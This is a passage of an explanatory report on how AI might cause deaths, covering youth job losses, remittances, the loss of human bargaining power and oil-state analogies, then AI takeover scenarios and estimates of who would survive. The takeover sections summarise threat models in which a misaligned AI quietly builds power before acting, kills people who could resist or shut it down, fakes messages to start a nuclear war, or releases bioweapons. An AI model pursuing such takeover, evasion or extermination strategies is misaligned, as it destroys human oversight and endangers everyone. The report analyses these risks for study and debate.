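Most measurements of actual job losses come from the United States, and they suggest that young workers were affected first. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll records covering millions of workers and found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to young workers in less exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations had not experienced a similar decline.

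Another study, by Atkinson and Yamco, also found a 13% fall for this age group between November 2022 and December 2025. Kandasamy reports in *GAGI* (2026) that this was mainly because young people looking for work were less likely to find it, and that layoffs played little part. Weekly wages in industries with high AI exposure rose by 16.7% from autumn 2022, compared with 7.5% in the whole economy. Experienced workers may therefore have gained while new graduates struggled to find jobs.

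AI may not be the only cause. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, and interest rates rose sharply in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly dealt with this by comparing workers within the same firms. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found almost no effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours in eleven occupations with high AI exposure, but their data end in 2024, and AI has become far more capable since.

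Employers increasingly blame AI for layoffs. Kandasamy cites counts by the consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas, in which US employers attributed 54,836 planned job cuts to AI in 2025 (4.5% of the total) and 27,645 in the first three months of 2026 (12.7%). Some companies may blame AI because it sounds better than weak sales. The counts also leave out jobs that companies never advertised, although young people seem to have lost out mainly in this way.

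Freelancers have lost work too. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) cites a study by Hui, Reshef and Zhou in which freelance writers and artists got less work and earned less after text and image generators appeared. A strong record with past clients did not protect them. Freelancers usually have no severance pay, and many have no unemployment insurance.

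No study has yet linked any of these losses to deaths. The Pennsylvania results may not apply directly, because those men had held their jobs for at least six years, whereas many of the young people affected by AI have not yet started a career. Schwandt and von Wachter's research on Americans who entered the labour market during a recession is a closer comparison. According to Finkelstein and colleagues, it found higher long-run death rates among them. If AI has the same effect, most of the deaths would come decades from now and would not appear in today's data.

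### Savings, benefits and remittances

Educated office workers in rich countries may lose their jobs first without suffering the most. Many have savings, severance pay or a partner with an income, and their death rates are already low. Public support varies widely even among rich countries. Kandasamy reports that unemployment benefits replace 64% of earnings in Denmark, 61% in Sweden and 38% in the United States. Denmark spends about 2% of its national income on retraining and helping people find work, compared with 0.1% in the United States.

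Savings and unemployment benefits suit someone who will find a similar job within a year. They would help an accountant less if AI permanently took over most accounting, because savings rarely last twenty years. New graduates have little saved, and in many countries they cannot claim full unemployment benefits until they have worked for a while. Manual workers could also lose income if former office workers compete for their jobs or stop paying for restaurants, cleaners and building work. Any of these groups might also lose bargaining power, which would make it harder for them to demand better support.

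In poorer countries, fewer people are likely to lose their jobs to AI directly, but each loss could do more damage. Singh and Vale worried about call-centre workers in the Philippines. A foreign company that replaces these workers with AI does not have to contribute to their support. The country also loses foreign currency, which it needs to import food, fuel and medicine. A family that depends on one call-centre wage may have few of the other means of getting food that Sen described.

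Poorer countries could also lose money that migrants send home. Murugan and colleagues report that these remittances make up about 25% of national income in Honduras, Guatemala and El Salvador, and that more than 80% comes from the United States. Remittances from Russia equal 37% of Tajikistan's national income. Tajikistan's own AI exposure is below average, but it is above average when remittances are included.

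The calculation probably overstates the immediate danger because it treats income from Russia as if it depended on the whole Russian economy, including its offices. Many Tajik migrants work on building sites, where AI has replaced few people so far. They would be at greater risk if robots improved or a slump stopped construction.

Suppose AI eliminated every job at risk in the World Bank's figures. The death rate among workers would be higher in poorer countries than in rich ones only if losing a job were more than about three times as deadly there. That may well be true where there are no unemployment benefits and patients pay for their own treatment, but many people in poor countries can fall back on a family farm or informal work. Nearly all the studies that link job loss to deaths come from the United States and northern Europe, so there is very little evidence either way. Governments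 in rich countries could tax the profits from AI to support their own unemployed, but workers in Manila would have no claim on that money.

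## Loss of political and economic bargaining power

Governments could tax the profits from AI to support people who lost their jobs, but only if they were willing to. Governments look after people partly because they depend on them. Workers produce most of the goods and pay much of the tax, soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and voters can remove a government that neglects them. If AI did most of the work, governments would depend on people less in several of these ways.

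*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could gradually lose power over culture as well as the economy and the state, without any rebellion by AI systems. *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays by Drago and Laine (2025), compares countries that will get their income from AI with countries that get it from oil.

Losing influence kills people only indirectly, mostly by making them more vulnerable to other dangers. Influential groups tend to get better hospitals, earlier warnings and food aid. Democracies, for example, have had fewer deaths from natural disasters than non-democracies.

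### Why states and firms might stop protecting people

In outline, the argument has four premises:

1. States and firms treat people well partly because they need their work, taxes, military service and votes.
2. AI will be able to supply most of what states and firms need.
3. States and firms that need people less will protect them less.
4. Nothing will correct this before it becomes very hard to reverse.

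People influence institutions on purpose when they vote, strike or boycott a company. Kulveit and colleagues think people may have even more influence simply because institutions need them. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, so most companies make things that ordinary people want and can afford. A state that needs skilled workers and willing soldiers also has a reason to build schools and extend political rights.

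There is some historical support for this. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite had bronze weapons, and that elite dominated the battlefield. Iron was common enough to arm much of the population. Power then spread more widely and economic inequality fell, according to research by MacInnes and colleagues that The Intelligence Curse cites.

Rulers who need workers may force them to work rather than bargain with them. Slave owners depended heavily on enslaved people's labour. After the Black Death made labour scarce, wages rose in much of western Europe, while landlords in parts of eastern Europe eventually bound peasants to the land. Being needed seems to help people mainly when they can refuse work or leave. Drago and Laine accept that liberal ideas and growing wealth made states more humane, and both could outlast the need for labour.

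Drago and Laine expect AI to replace office workers from the bottom up. A company would first hire fewer graduates, then lay off junior staff and later managers, until only the top executives remained. Some boards might eventually replace them too. Any company that kept its staff out of loyalty would have higher costs than its competitors. The employment data so far fit the first step, but they cannot show whether the rest will follow.

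Governments could replace people too. Taxes on AI profits could make up for lost taxes on wages, and automated surveillance and weapons could do the work of police officers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI systems could draft laws and decide court cases, perhaps in ways that few people could follow.

Votes are harder to replace, but AI could influence how people cast them. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts that the UN set up, cites laboratory research in which a model designed to persuade shifted opposition voters by up to 25 percentage points. The effect may be much smaller in a real campaign, where voters hear from both sides.

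Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable or even grow richer but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs while the economy grows, perhaps because AI companies outbid them for land and energy. Absolute disempowerment could kill many people, much as lost purchasing power did in Sen's account of the Bengal famine.

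Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income might not preserve people's bargaining power, because people would then depend on the government for money while the government no longer depended on them for taxes. Companies could use their growing wealth to lobby against the tax, and a country that restrained AI might fall behind its rivals. Voters might also struggle to organise if AI systems produced most of their news and entertainment.

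Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss of human influence could end in extinction, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it. They suggest measuring how much influence people still have, taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and developing AI "delegates" to represent people's interests. They expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because companies and states will try harder to get around them as they become more costly.

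In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that in this account every feedback makes things worse and people slide towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Jedlička expects serious social conflict, possibly before AI can do what people fear, because people act on their expectations, just as depositors who expect a bank to fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money.

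The objection is somewhat unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance and why it might fail. But it is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would be smooth. Workers would probably resist while they could still disrupt the economy. Resistance might preserve their influence, though the conflict could also kill people.

Researchers also disagree about how likely this outcome is. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats the breakdown of democratic and egalitarian institutions as a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very bad outcome. Drago and Laine treat a similar outcome as the default. The likelihood depends largely on whether governments neglect people they no longer need, and the best evidence comes from oil states.

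### What oil states show

A rentier state gets most of its income from a resource such as oil, and little from taxing its people. Many resource-rich countries have grown more slowly and remained poorer than countries with more varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse. In The Intelligence Curse, Drago and Laine attribute much of this pattern to incentives. A government funded by oil needs ports and pipelines, but it would not earn more from better schools. They expect AI to have a stronger effect, because oil runs out and oil states still need human soldiers and officials.

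One cited example is the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has an estimated $24 trillion in untapped minerals, while about 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. This is weak evidence because unmined minerals bring in no revenue and the country has been through long wars.

The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, quoted by Drago and Laine, compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Each country earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. The two measures may not cover the same ages, but the gap in 2010 is about 100 deaths per 1,000 births. In a country with 500,000 births a year, that gap would mean 50,000 more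 deaths a year.

Resource income therefore does not determine how a government treats its people. Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt, and Oman's ruler was fighting an armed rebellion in the early 1970s. Drago and Laine reply that a government with advanced AI could detect and defeat almost any revolt. If they are right, Oman is a poor guide to an autocracy with advanced AI, because such a government would face little of the threat that helped Omanis.

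Norway is the usual example of an oil state that treats its citizens well. It is good evidence that a strong democracy can share a windfall, but it has always needed its citizens' work. Its oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, yet oil provides only about 30% of government revenue, compared with 75% in Saudi Arabia. Norwegians still do most of the work and pay most of the taxes. Norway had also been a stable democracy with honest officials for decades before it found oil, which is true of few countries.

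The broader evidence on oil and democracy is mixed. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic avoided the harm. Haber and Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for resource wealth to cause dictatorship. Andersen and Ross (2014) replied that oil did hinder democracy after the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies. This difference in ownership may matter for AI, because its profits go first to private companies, and a government that cannot tax them gains little independence from its voters.

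The Gulf states count against the theory that governments protect people mainly because they need their labour. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners make up close to nine in ten residents and do most of the work, but citizens receive most of the benefits. The ruling families can deport angry migrants but have to worry about angry citizens. Citizenship there seems to protect people much more than useful work does. If the same is true in countries that AI makes rich, their citizens may do fairly well without jobs, while foreigners may do badly.

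### Who would lose influence first

Different groups have different kinds of bargaining power, so they would probably lose it at different times.

| Group | Main bargaining power today | What could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| People outside the labour force | Votes, savings, support from relatives | Falling taxes on wages, competition for benefits |
| Workers | Ability to strike or leave, taxes, votes | Automation of their tasks |
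| Citizens of countries without AI firms | Cheap labour, raw materials | Automation abroad, dependence on foreign AI |
| Soldiers, police and officials | Ability to refuse orders | Automated weapons, surveillance and administration |
| Owners and operators of AI | Control of the systems | Seizure by the state, delegation of decisions to AI |

Pensioners in rich democracies have considerable political power because they vote, even though they have no labour to withhold. Children, prisoners and undocumented migrants usually cannot vote and are in a weaker position. Disabled people of working age can generally vote, but they would have to compete for support with millions of newly unemployed people.

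Pensioners could lose income early in the transition. In many countries, taxes on wages pay for pensions, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns that a shift of income from labour to capital could cause fiscal problems in countries that tax labour. A government could tax AI companies instead if it had jurisdiction over them.

New graduates would probably lose bargaining power before senior staff, and office workers before people whose jobs require physical skill. A strike by junior accountants would achieve little if AI could take over their work immediately. Electricians and nurses might keep their influence until robots could do their jobs.

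Citizens of countries without AI firms might lose influence before many workers in the United States do. In 2025, according to the panel, the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI computing clusters, China had 15%, and all other countries combined had 10%. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models that year, Chinese institutions 35, and institutions elsewhere 13. Private companies developed 91% of notable models, so even the American and Chinese governments do not directly make many of the decisions about these models.

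The panel distinguishes access to AI from control over it. A hospital in Kenya can use an American model but cannot fully inspect it, and the provider could withdraw it. The panel also reports that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the main discussions on AI governance. At the launch of the panel's report, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that governments and the public will lose influence over AI if it keeps advancing before countries agree on common rules (UN News, 2026).

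*Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) explains why Global South countries could also lose economic leverage. Many of them have grown by offering cheap labour to foreign companies and exporting manufactured goods. If AI and robots became cheaper than those workers, companies could move production back to rich countries. A poor country would then have less to offer in trade negotiations, and other countries would not worry if it threatened to close its factories. Countries with minerals needed for AI hardware might keep some leverage, although the Congolese example suggests that ordinary people may not benefit from it.

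Drago and Laine add that rich countries might accept fewer immigrants, since the main economic reason to admit them is their work. Someone in a country without AI firms could therefore lose both a job and the chance to find one abroad.

The owners and operators of AI would probably keep their influence longest, but they could lose it too. Governments, especially those with automated armies, could seize their companies. Owners and operators could also lose control gradually if AI systems made business decisions faster than anyone could check them. Kulveit and colleagues think power could pass from all humans to AI systems in this way, while much of the debate on inequality is about which humans will have it.

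This order applies to influence but might not apply to deaths. A former banker in London could lose more influence than a farmer in Burundi who never had much, but the farmer would be more likely to die if food or medicine became scarce.

### Repression and war

Repressive governments have usually needed many helpers. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 90,000 employees and more than 170,000 informers, in a country of about 16 million people. Helpers can also change sides. In August 1991 members of an elite Soviet unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup they were supposed to support collapsed.

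AI could make autocrats less dependent on informers and obedient soldiers. Abungu and colleagues describe AI agents that monitor dissidents continuously, censor their writing and send them threats. They also suggest that autocrats may prefer AI weapons to human forces because machines, if anyone can control them, are less likely to disobey out of conscience or overthrow the ruler. Many countries in the global South have weak courts and recent experience of dictatorship, and their civil society groups often lack money. Abungu and colleagues cite reports that governments in Uganda and Zimbabwe already use AI surveillance against journalists, politicians and activists.

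Such a government would presumably most endanger political opponents, journalists and members of persecuted minorities. It is unclear whether it would kill more people than today's dictatorships do. It might never need to shoot at a crowd if it could arrest protest organisers in advance, but without the fear of mutiny it could also order massacres that human soldiers would refuse to carry out. Abungu and colleagues give no death rates by group, and their argument rests on these countries' existing weaknesses. The figures for Oman and Equatorial Guinea suggest that a secure autocrat's neglect could kill more people than violence does.

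Using machines in place of soldiers would protect those soldiers, but Abungu and colleagues argue that it could also make wars more likely, since leaders who lose fewer soldiers face less anger at home. Suppose a war kills 5,000 of the attacker's soldiers and 50,000 people in the country under attack. If machines cut the attacker's losses to 500, each war would kill 50,500 people instead of 55,000. But if wars also became twice as common, total deaths would rise to 101,000, and about 99% of the dead would be from countries under attack.

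The example assumes that the weapons are no more accurate and that the victims cannot strike back. More precise weapons might spare civilians, and cheap drones could help a weak country defend itself, though they could also help militias. Abungu and colleagues note that foreign powers already supply weapons to conflicts in poorer countries, and that Iran, Russia and the United Arab Emirates have been accused of sending drones and other arms to the sides in Sudan's war. Poor countries could therefore suffer AI-enabled wars even if they have no AI industry.

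### Why protection might last

Elections may continue to protect people who do no useful work. Pensioners are the best evidence, since they often receive generous support long after they stop working. Today's workers may support pensions because they expect to grow old, but nearly everyone in an automated economy would need the same support, which should make it popular. Drago and Laine's best case is a much richer and more unequal Norway, where everyone lives well but few people can change their position in society.

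Property rights could also help people who own shares, land or pension funds, but not the many people who own almost no property. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that ownership is enough to protect owners, and cite Millidge's example of English landowners, who started in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution. However, many of those landowners stayed rich for generations, so the example fits relative disempowerment better than absolute.

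Cheap AI might strengthen weak groups. A tenant could use it to fight an eviction, and a small country could use it to prepare for trade talks. Rein Tammsaar, Estonia's ambassador to the UN, calls AI a potential "great equalizer" in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), but he adds that developing countries fear they may never catch up. Models that anyone can download are particularly useful to these groups, because their developers cannot later take them away.

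Downloadable models make AI more like iron in the earlier comparison, but the concentration of computing power makes it more like bronze. A government with a million times as much computing power as its opponents might defeat them even if both sides used the same model. In a United Nations press release (2026), UN envoy Amandeep Singh Gill says that AI's benefits go where institutions, skills and data already exist. People who do receive benefits, such as good legal advice, still do not regain the power to strike.

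The most hopeful reply is that growth could make it very cheap to support everyone. The UN panel cites a full-automation scenario in which output rises about tenfold while real wages fall sharply. Suppose a country produces $50,000 per person and a decent life costs $20,000. Supporting everyone would take 40% of output today but only 4% after a tenfold rise, if the price of necessities stayed the same. Drago and Laine worry that paying for this could make a country fall behind its competitors, but spending 4% of output would probably not be a serious handicap.

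The price of necessities might rise, since growth does not create more land. A larger problem is that governments do not always pay for what they can afford. Equatorial Guinea's resource income could have paid for basic health care many times over. Democracies have a much better record with their own citizens, but rich countries as a group spend well under 1% of their national income on foreign aid. If that share stayed the same, a tenfold rise in output would bring ten times as much aid. This could prevent many deaths, but recipients would have no way to insist that it continue.

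## AI takeovers that leave survivors

An AI takeover would end people's influence much faster than gradual disempowerment, and it could also kill most of them. Nothing like it has happened, so estimates of the death toll are guesses about how AI systems would behave once nobody could stop them. One of the main disagreements is whether a takeover could kill, say, half of humanity and then stop.

### Greenblatt's estimate

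In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, writes that if misaligned AI systems took over, he would expect about 50% of the people now alive to die, and he puts the chance of extinction in that case at about 25%. His estimates exclude cases in which AI systems gain power through deals with people and mostly honour those deals. He describes the notes as "pretty low-effort" and the topic as very speculative.

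Greenblatt considers three causes of death in an AI takeover. AI systems might kill people to win or keep power, kill them as a side effect of industrial expansion, or actively want to kill or alter them.

| Cause | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| Active motives to kill | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself | No figure, but 25% of people die on average | 5% |

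The figures for the takeover itself assume that industrial expansion does not cause extinction.

Greenblatt thinks the takeover itself could kill most people or almost nobody. A weaker AI system would have more reason to kill, because it could not be confident of winning otherwise. Earlier failed attempts might also kill many people, especially if there were many rogue systems and one of them stood to gain from a pandemic. But an AI system might avoid killing people if it needed human allies for a while.

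Greenblatt's guess of 25% rests partly on human coups, which usually kill only a small fraction of a country's people. A commenter on the post objects that coup leaders want a population to rule and have to worry about foreign sanctions, while an AI system would not. This makes coups a weak precedent. Greenblatt's better argument is that mass killing early on would provoke a strong response, whereas an AI system that waited could build up power quietly until killing people hardly affected its chances of success.

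After a takeover, AI systems would expand industry, perhaps building so many factories and power plants that the oceans boiled, or taking the living world apart for energy and materials. Greenblatt thinks this would kill everyone unless the AI systems had some reason to prevent those deaths. He considers active motives to kill much less likely. Such motives might arise because training data is full of material about people, which could leave an AI system with strange preferences about them.

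The three chances of extinction add up to a little under 25%. In the other 75% of cases, Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die from all causes together, so the expected share of humanity that dies is

25% × 100% + 75% × 35% ≈ 51%

"Death" here includes forced changes that a person would consider as bad as dying, or that would turn them into a very different person, such as rewiring everyone's brain to approve of the AI. It also includes uploading, which means scanning someone's brain and running it as a computer program, unless the person agrees or would be fine with it on reflection. If an AI system uploaded everybody, a person who welcomed this would count as a survivor, while someone who objected on religious grounds might count as dead. Greenblatt says that counting every upload without informed consent as a death would not change his numbers much.

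In his estimate, extinction means that everyone is dead within 300 years because of the takeover, so a small group that outlived the takeover and then died out in that time would not count as survivors. Sienicki and Sienicki, by contrast, do not call a population extinct while any of its members are alive, even if it can no longer reproduce.

### Why a slight preference might be enough

A powerful AI system could keep people alive with a very small share of its resources. Greenblatt thinks that moving everyone into shelters would probably delay industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. A delay would reduce the resources available to a system expanding into space, because distant galaxies are constantly moving out of reach, but he estimates the loss at well under a billionth of what the system could eventually use. A system willing to give up that much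 could save people.

An AI system might be willing to spare humanity because of its training, or because someone else would reward it for doing so. Greenblatt thinks that aliens who cared about humanity might offer such a reward. He also gives weight to "acausal trade", in which parties who can never communicate each do what the other wants because they predict that the other will reciprocate.

Greenblatt puts the chance of at least a small motivation to keep people alive at 85%, and the chance that it would not be enough at 20%. This gives a 68% chance (0.85 × 0.8) that the motivation exists and is enough. It might not be enough if AI systems were impatient, were racing one another, or never acted on such a minor goal. He then raises the result slightly, because some systems might care about people a lot and others might not want to expand quickly. That leaves the 25% chance of mass death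 in the table. A slight preference would do little to prevent deaths from the takeover itself, since a system that had to kill people to win would not give up winning for something it barely cared about.

One commenter thinks this confuses two kinds of caring. A shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the budget on apples. Similarly, an AI system might like having people around but still choose an extra galaxy over them every time. Greenblatt replies that he means a willingness to make small sacrifices, which people often show. He argues that few people would kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. This is true of people, but the dispute is about whether it would be true of AI systems.

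In the comments, Greenblatt later raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills most people to about 35%, and of the chance that it causes something like extinction to about 25%. If his other figures stayed the same, the total chance of extinction would be about a third. In an earlier discussion, he put the chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people at 50%, and later cut it to 20%. His estimates have changed a lot in both directions without any new evidence about takeovers, so small differences between them mean very little.

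In the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that people might survive, but call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone (*So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*). They argue in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* that any weak preference about people would mix with an AI system's other preferences. People who want to preserve nature might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children, if they could, and an AI system that wanted to preserve humanity might likewise alter it. Soares adds, in a reply to Greenblatt, that people would at best end up as something like zoo animals.

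Their argument gives more reason to doubt that the future will be good than to doubt that people will survive. People survive in several of their examples. In one, an AI system governs them forever by the moral values of the 2020s. In another, it keeps them apart so that they cannot kill one another. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* treats survival without power as a likely outcome if AI systems give at least slight weight to human welfare.

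Soares gives a second reason to expect extinction in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). People who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first, and killing everyone looks easier than monitoring everyone. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replies that even a moderately advanced civilisation could protect itself from humanity using much less than a trillionth of its resources. He thinks billions of deaths are about 50% likely after a takeover, and that the most likely causes are wars between AI systems and takeovers by weak ones. Soares's argument therefore seems to apply best to the early part of a takeover, when an AI system could not yet safely ignore people.

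### Levin's reply

John Clark Levin expects either relatively few deaths or near-total extinction. He doubts that an AI system would kill billions by building carelessly and then leave the survivors alone, because people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight back. Either they would win early or the AI system would exterminate them to end the threat.

He also argues that defences tend to fail all at once. Hospitals keep deaths low in an epidemic until they run out of beds and medicine, and then the death rate can rise more than tenfold. An army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy, but if it loses, a massacre may follow. Armies, hospitals, power grids and factories could collapse together in a war with a superintelligence, leaving little to limit the deaths.

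Levin compares a takeover to an airliner accident. Most accidents kill nobody. Of those that kill anyone, roughly half kill everyone on board. Only a small minority kill around 35% or 50%, because few combinations of speed and angle produce a crash that about half the passengers survive. He thinks the range of AI abilities and intentions that would kill about half of humanity is similarly narrow.

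A weakness of the comparison is that everyone on a plane crashes together, while humanity is more like the passengers of many planes. Even if each crash killed everyone aboard or no one, half of the planes could crash while the others landed safely. The Black Death, for example, devastated some regions and barely affected others. But an AI system, unlike plague bacteria, might search for survivors. Levin's argument is therefore more convincing for deliberate extermination than for deaths from failing services or a war between AI systems.

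A nuclear war is a possible middle case. Another commenter suggests that an AI system could start one with faked messages, then rebuild with robots. Greenblatt guesses that such a war would kill fewer than 25% of people. Xia and colleagues' famine model gives a much higher toll of more than five billion deaths for a war between the United States and Russia, though it does not include an AI system that might help produce food. Either result would leave many survivors, at least at first.

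### How many of the deaths leave survivors

Levin gives a 29% chance that superintelligence kills everyone or keeps only a tiny fraction of people alive in zoo-like conditions. He gives an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. These figures cover all outcomes, with or without a takeover, while Greenblatt's apply only if a takeover happens. If one does, Levin expects about 89% of people to die.

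He does not say how many people would die on average in the middle band. The table assumes half.

| Expected deaths, as a share of humanity | Greenblatt (given a takeover) | Levin (all outcomes) |
|---|---|---|
| In extinction or near-extinction | 25% | 29% |
| In outcomes with many survivors | 26% | 4% |
| Total | 51% | 33% |
| Part of the total in outcomes with many survivors | About half | About an eighth |

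The assumption is probably close to Levin's own. If takeovers are the outcomes that kill more than 1% of people, their probability is 37%, and dividing 33 by 37 gives his figure of 89%. If the middle band killed 20% of people on average, its share of the total would fall to about 5%, and at 80% it would rise to about 18%. Outcomes that kill fewer than 1% of people would add less than one percentage point to the total.

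Levin's 29% also combines extinction with outcomes that leave a few people alive, and he does not say how likely each is. If outcomes with a few survivors made up half of it, more than half of the expected deaths under his estimates would occur in outcomes with some survivors. Under Greenblatt's later, more pessimistic figures for industrial expansion, outcomes with survivors would account for roughly 40% of expected deaths if 35% of people still died in them.

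On Greenblatt's original figures, a takeover would cause about two billion expected deaths in outcomes with survivors. An assessment that counted only extinction would leave out all of these deaths. Greenblatt and Levin both doubt that their disagreement should much affect what people do about AI.

### Who would survive

Greenblatt, Levin, Yudkowsky and Soares discuss how many people would die, but none estimates death rates for different groups. The claims below about particular groups are therefore mostly inferences from their arguments and from past disasters.

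Who died in an AI takeover would depend on how the takeover caused deaths. An AI system could kill indiscriminately, for example by releasing a pathogen that killed nearly everyone. It could also kill strategically, targeting people who could resist, such as soldiers, officials, engineers and the populations of rival states. Other people could die incidentally because AI systems built where they lived or because services they depended on stopped working.

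If an AI system killed people because they could threaten it, they could face a much higher risk of death than everyone else and still be a minority of the dead. Suppose one million people in a country of 100 million could threaten the system. The system kills half of them, and disruption from the takeover kills 1% of everyone else. People in the targeted group are 50 times as likely to die as other people, but they account for only 500,000 of the 1.49 million deaths. The other victims would probably include many old and sick people, who die first in a long blackout.

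#### Wealth

Money would probably help most against incidental deaths, and mainly at the start. A rich family could buy a generator, store food and leave a city early. But money would not protect them if the planet became too hot to live on, and it might become useless much sooner.

Wealth would matter for longer if AI systems respected human property. *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (Filan 2026) is an interview with Assadi, who works for Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI labs. He argues that AI systems with their own property would not want to steal from people or kill them, even if people did no useful work. The other 49 American states could change the law and seize everything in Alaska, worth around a trillion dollars, but everyone else would then fear being next and have less reason to work or invest. An AI system that expected newer models to replace it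 would likewise fear a rule that allowed the useful to take property from those who do no useful work.

Filan objects that the Alaskan comparison depends on Alaskans being much like other Americans. AI systems could clearly distinguish those who still produce something from those who do not, and seize property only from the second group. AI systems might also avoid becoming obsolete by upgrading themselves in ways people could not. Assadi answers that people might be upgraded too, for instance as digital copies.

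Assadi's argument is mainly a reason to think a violent takeover would not happen. If one happened anyway, AI systems would already have broken the rules that protect owners. In Assadi's example of failed expropriation, the Bolsheviks confiscated almost all of Russia's land and factories after 1917. Industrial output fell by 80%, which supports his claim that expropriation is foolish, but the Bolsheviks still tried it. If AI systems still followed property law after seizing power, people who owned land and shares would probably live far better than those who had only their wages.

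#### Remoteness

A scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that wiping out humanity would be harder than many people believe. If an AI system stopped killing once people no longer threatened it, those in remote places would be more likely to survive. A herder in Mongolia, for example, poses little threat to an AI system and does not rely on a power grid, so would probably outlive most people in Shanghai.

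Shelter would help much less if the AI system wanted everyone dead. Cityview (2025) quotes the grimmest version of *AI 2027*, a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and others. An AI system secretly infects almost everyone with biological weapons released in major cities, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and the AI system hunts down the few survivors in bunkers and submarines. Greenblatt notes that in this scenario the killing makes almost no difference to whether the takeover succeeds, so a system with slightly different preferences might have left the survivors alone, or not attacked at all.

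Industrial expansion could reverse the advantage of living somewhere remote. If AI systems rounded people up into shelters before the environment became deadly, people in cities would be the easiest to collect. Those in remote places might be the last to get in, although a system with effectively all power could presumably find them. AI systems might also build on empty land first.

#### Usefulness

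An AI system that could not yet run everything with robots would need people to maintain power stations, chip factories and data centres. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein imagine that AI systems would keep hiring people for such work. During a takeover, these technicians might be safer than bankers or lawyers, and their families might be safer too if the AI system needed willing workers. But a technician who can keep a data centre running can also shut it down, so the same skill could make them a target.

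This protection would probably end when the robots improved. In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the number of horses fell by more than 80% from its peak around 1910, even though some farms still needed them. People keep most of the remaining horses because they like them. If people survived for a similar reason, their survival would depend on the AI system's tastes, and nobody can predict from a person's income or nationality whether they would be among the survivors.

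After an AI takeover, even people whose labour was useful might die if they occupied land the AI could use. Economists have long argued that two parties can gain from trade even when one is better at everything. Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) that the possibility of such gains did not protect Native Americans, whose labour was not necessarily worth more to Europeans than their land. By the same reasoning, people living on valuable land or mineral deposits could be in more danger than people with the same skills elsewhere.

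#### A role in building AI

Staff at AI companies might learn of the danger early, as crews often did in shipwrecks. They could then warn their families, leave for somewhere safer or try to switch the system off.

If Soares is right that an AI system would treat a rival superintelligence as a threat, the people best able to build one would be among its first targets. Many of them work in a few well-known offices, and the system might have read their messages for years. A system that still needed help with its own development might spare some of them for a time, or try to recruit them. If the takeover were quiet, they would also get no earlier warning than anyone else.

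## Who pays for the damage and the recovery

People who survived an AI takeover would probably have nobody to seek compensation from. After a smaller failure, victims might recover some of their losses from an insurer, the company responsible, their own government or foreign donors. That money could prevent some deaths, since some of the deaths that follow storms and layoffs seem to happen because families run out of money.

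| Route | Who can usually claim | Where it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance | People and firms with a policy that covers the harm | Poor people often have no policy, and insurers avoid losses that hit everyone at once |
| Liability | People who can prove that a company wrongfully harmed them | The company cannot pay, or a court refuses the case |
| State relief | Residents who meet the programme's rules | Property owners often gain most, and poor states have little to give |
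| Foreign aid | Nobody has a legal right to it | Donors choose whom to help |

### Insurance and state relief

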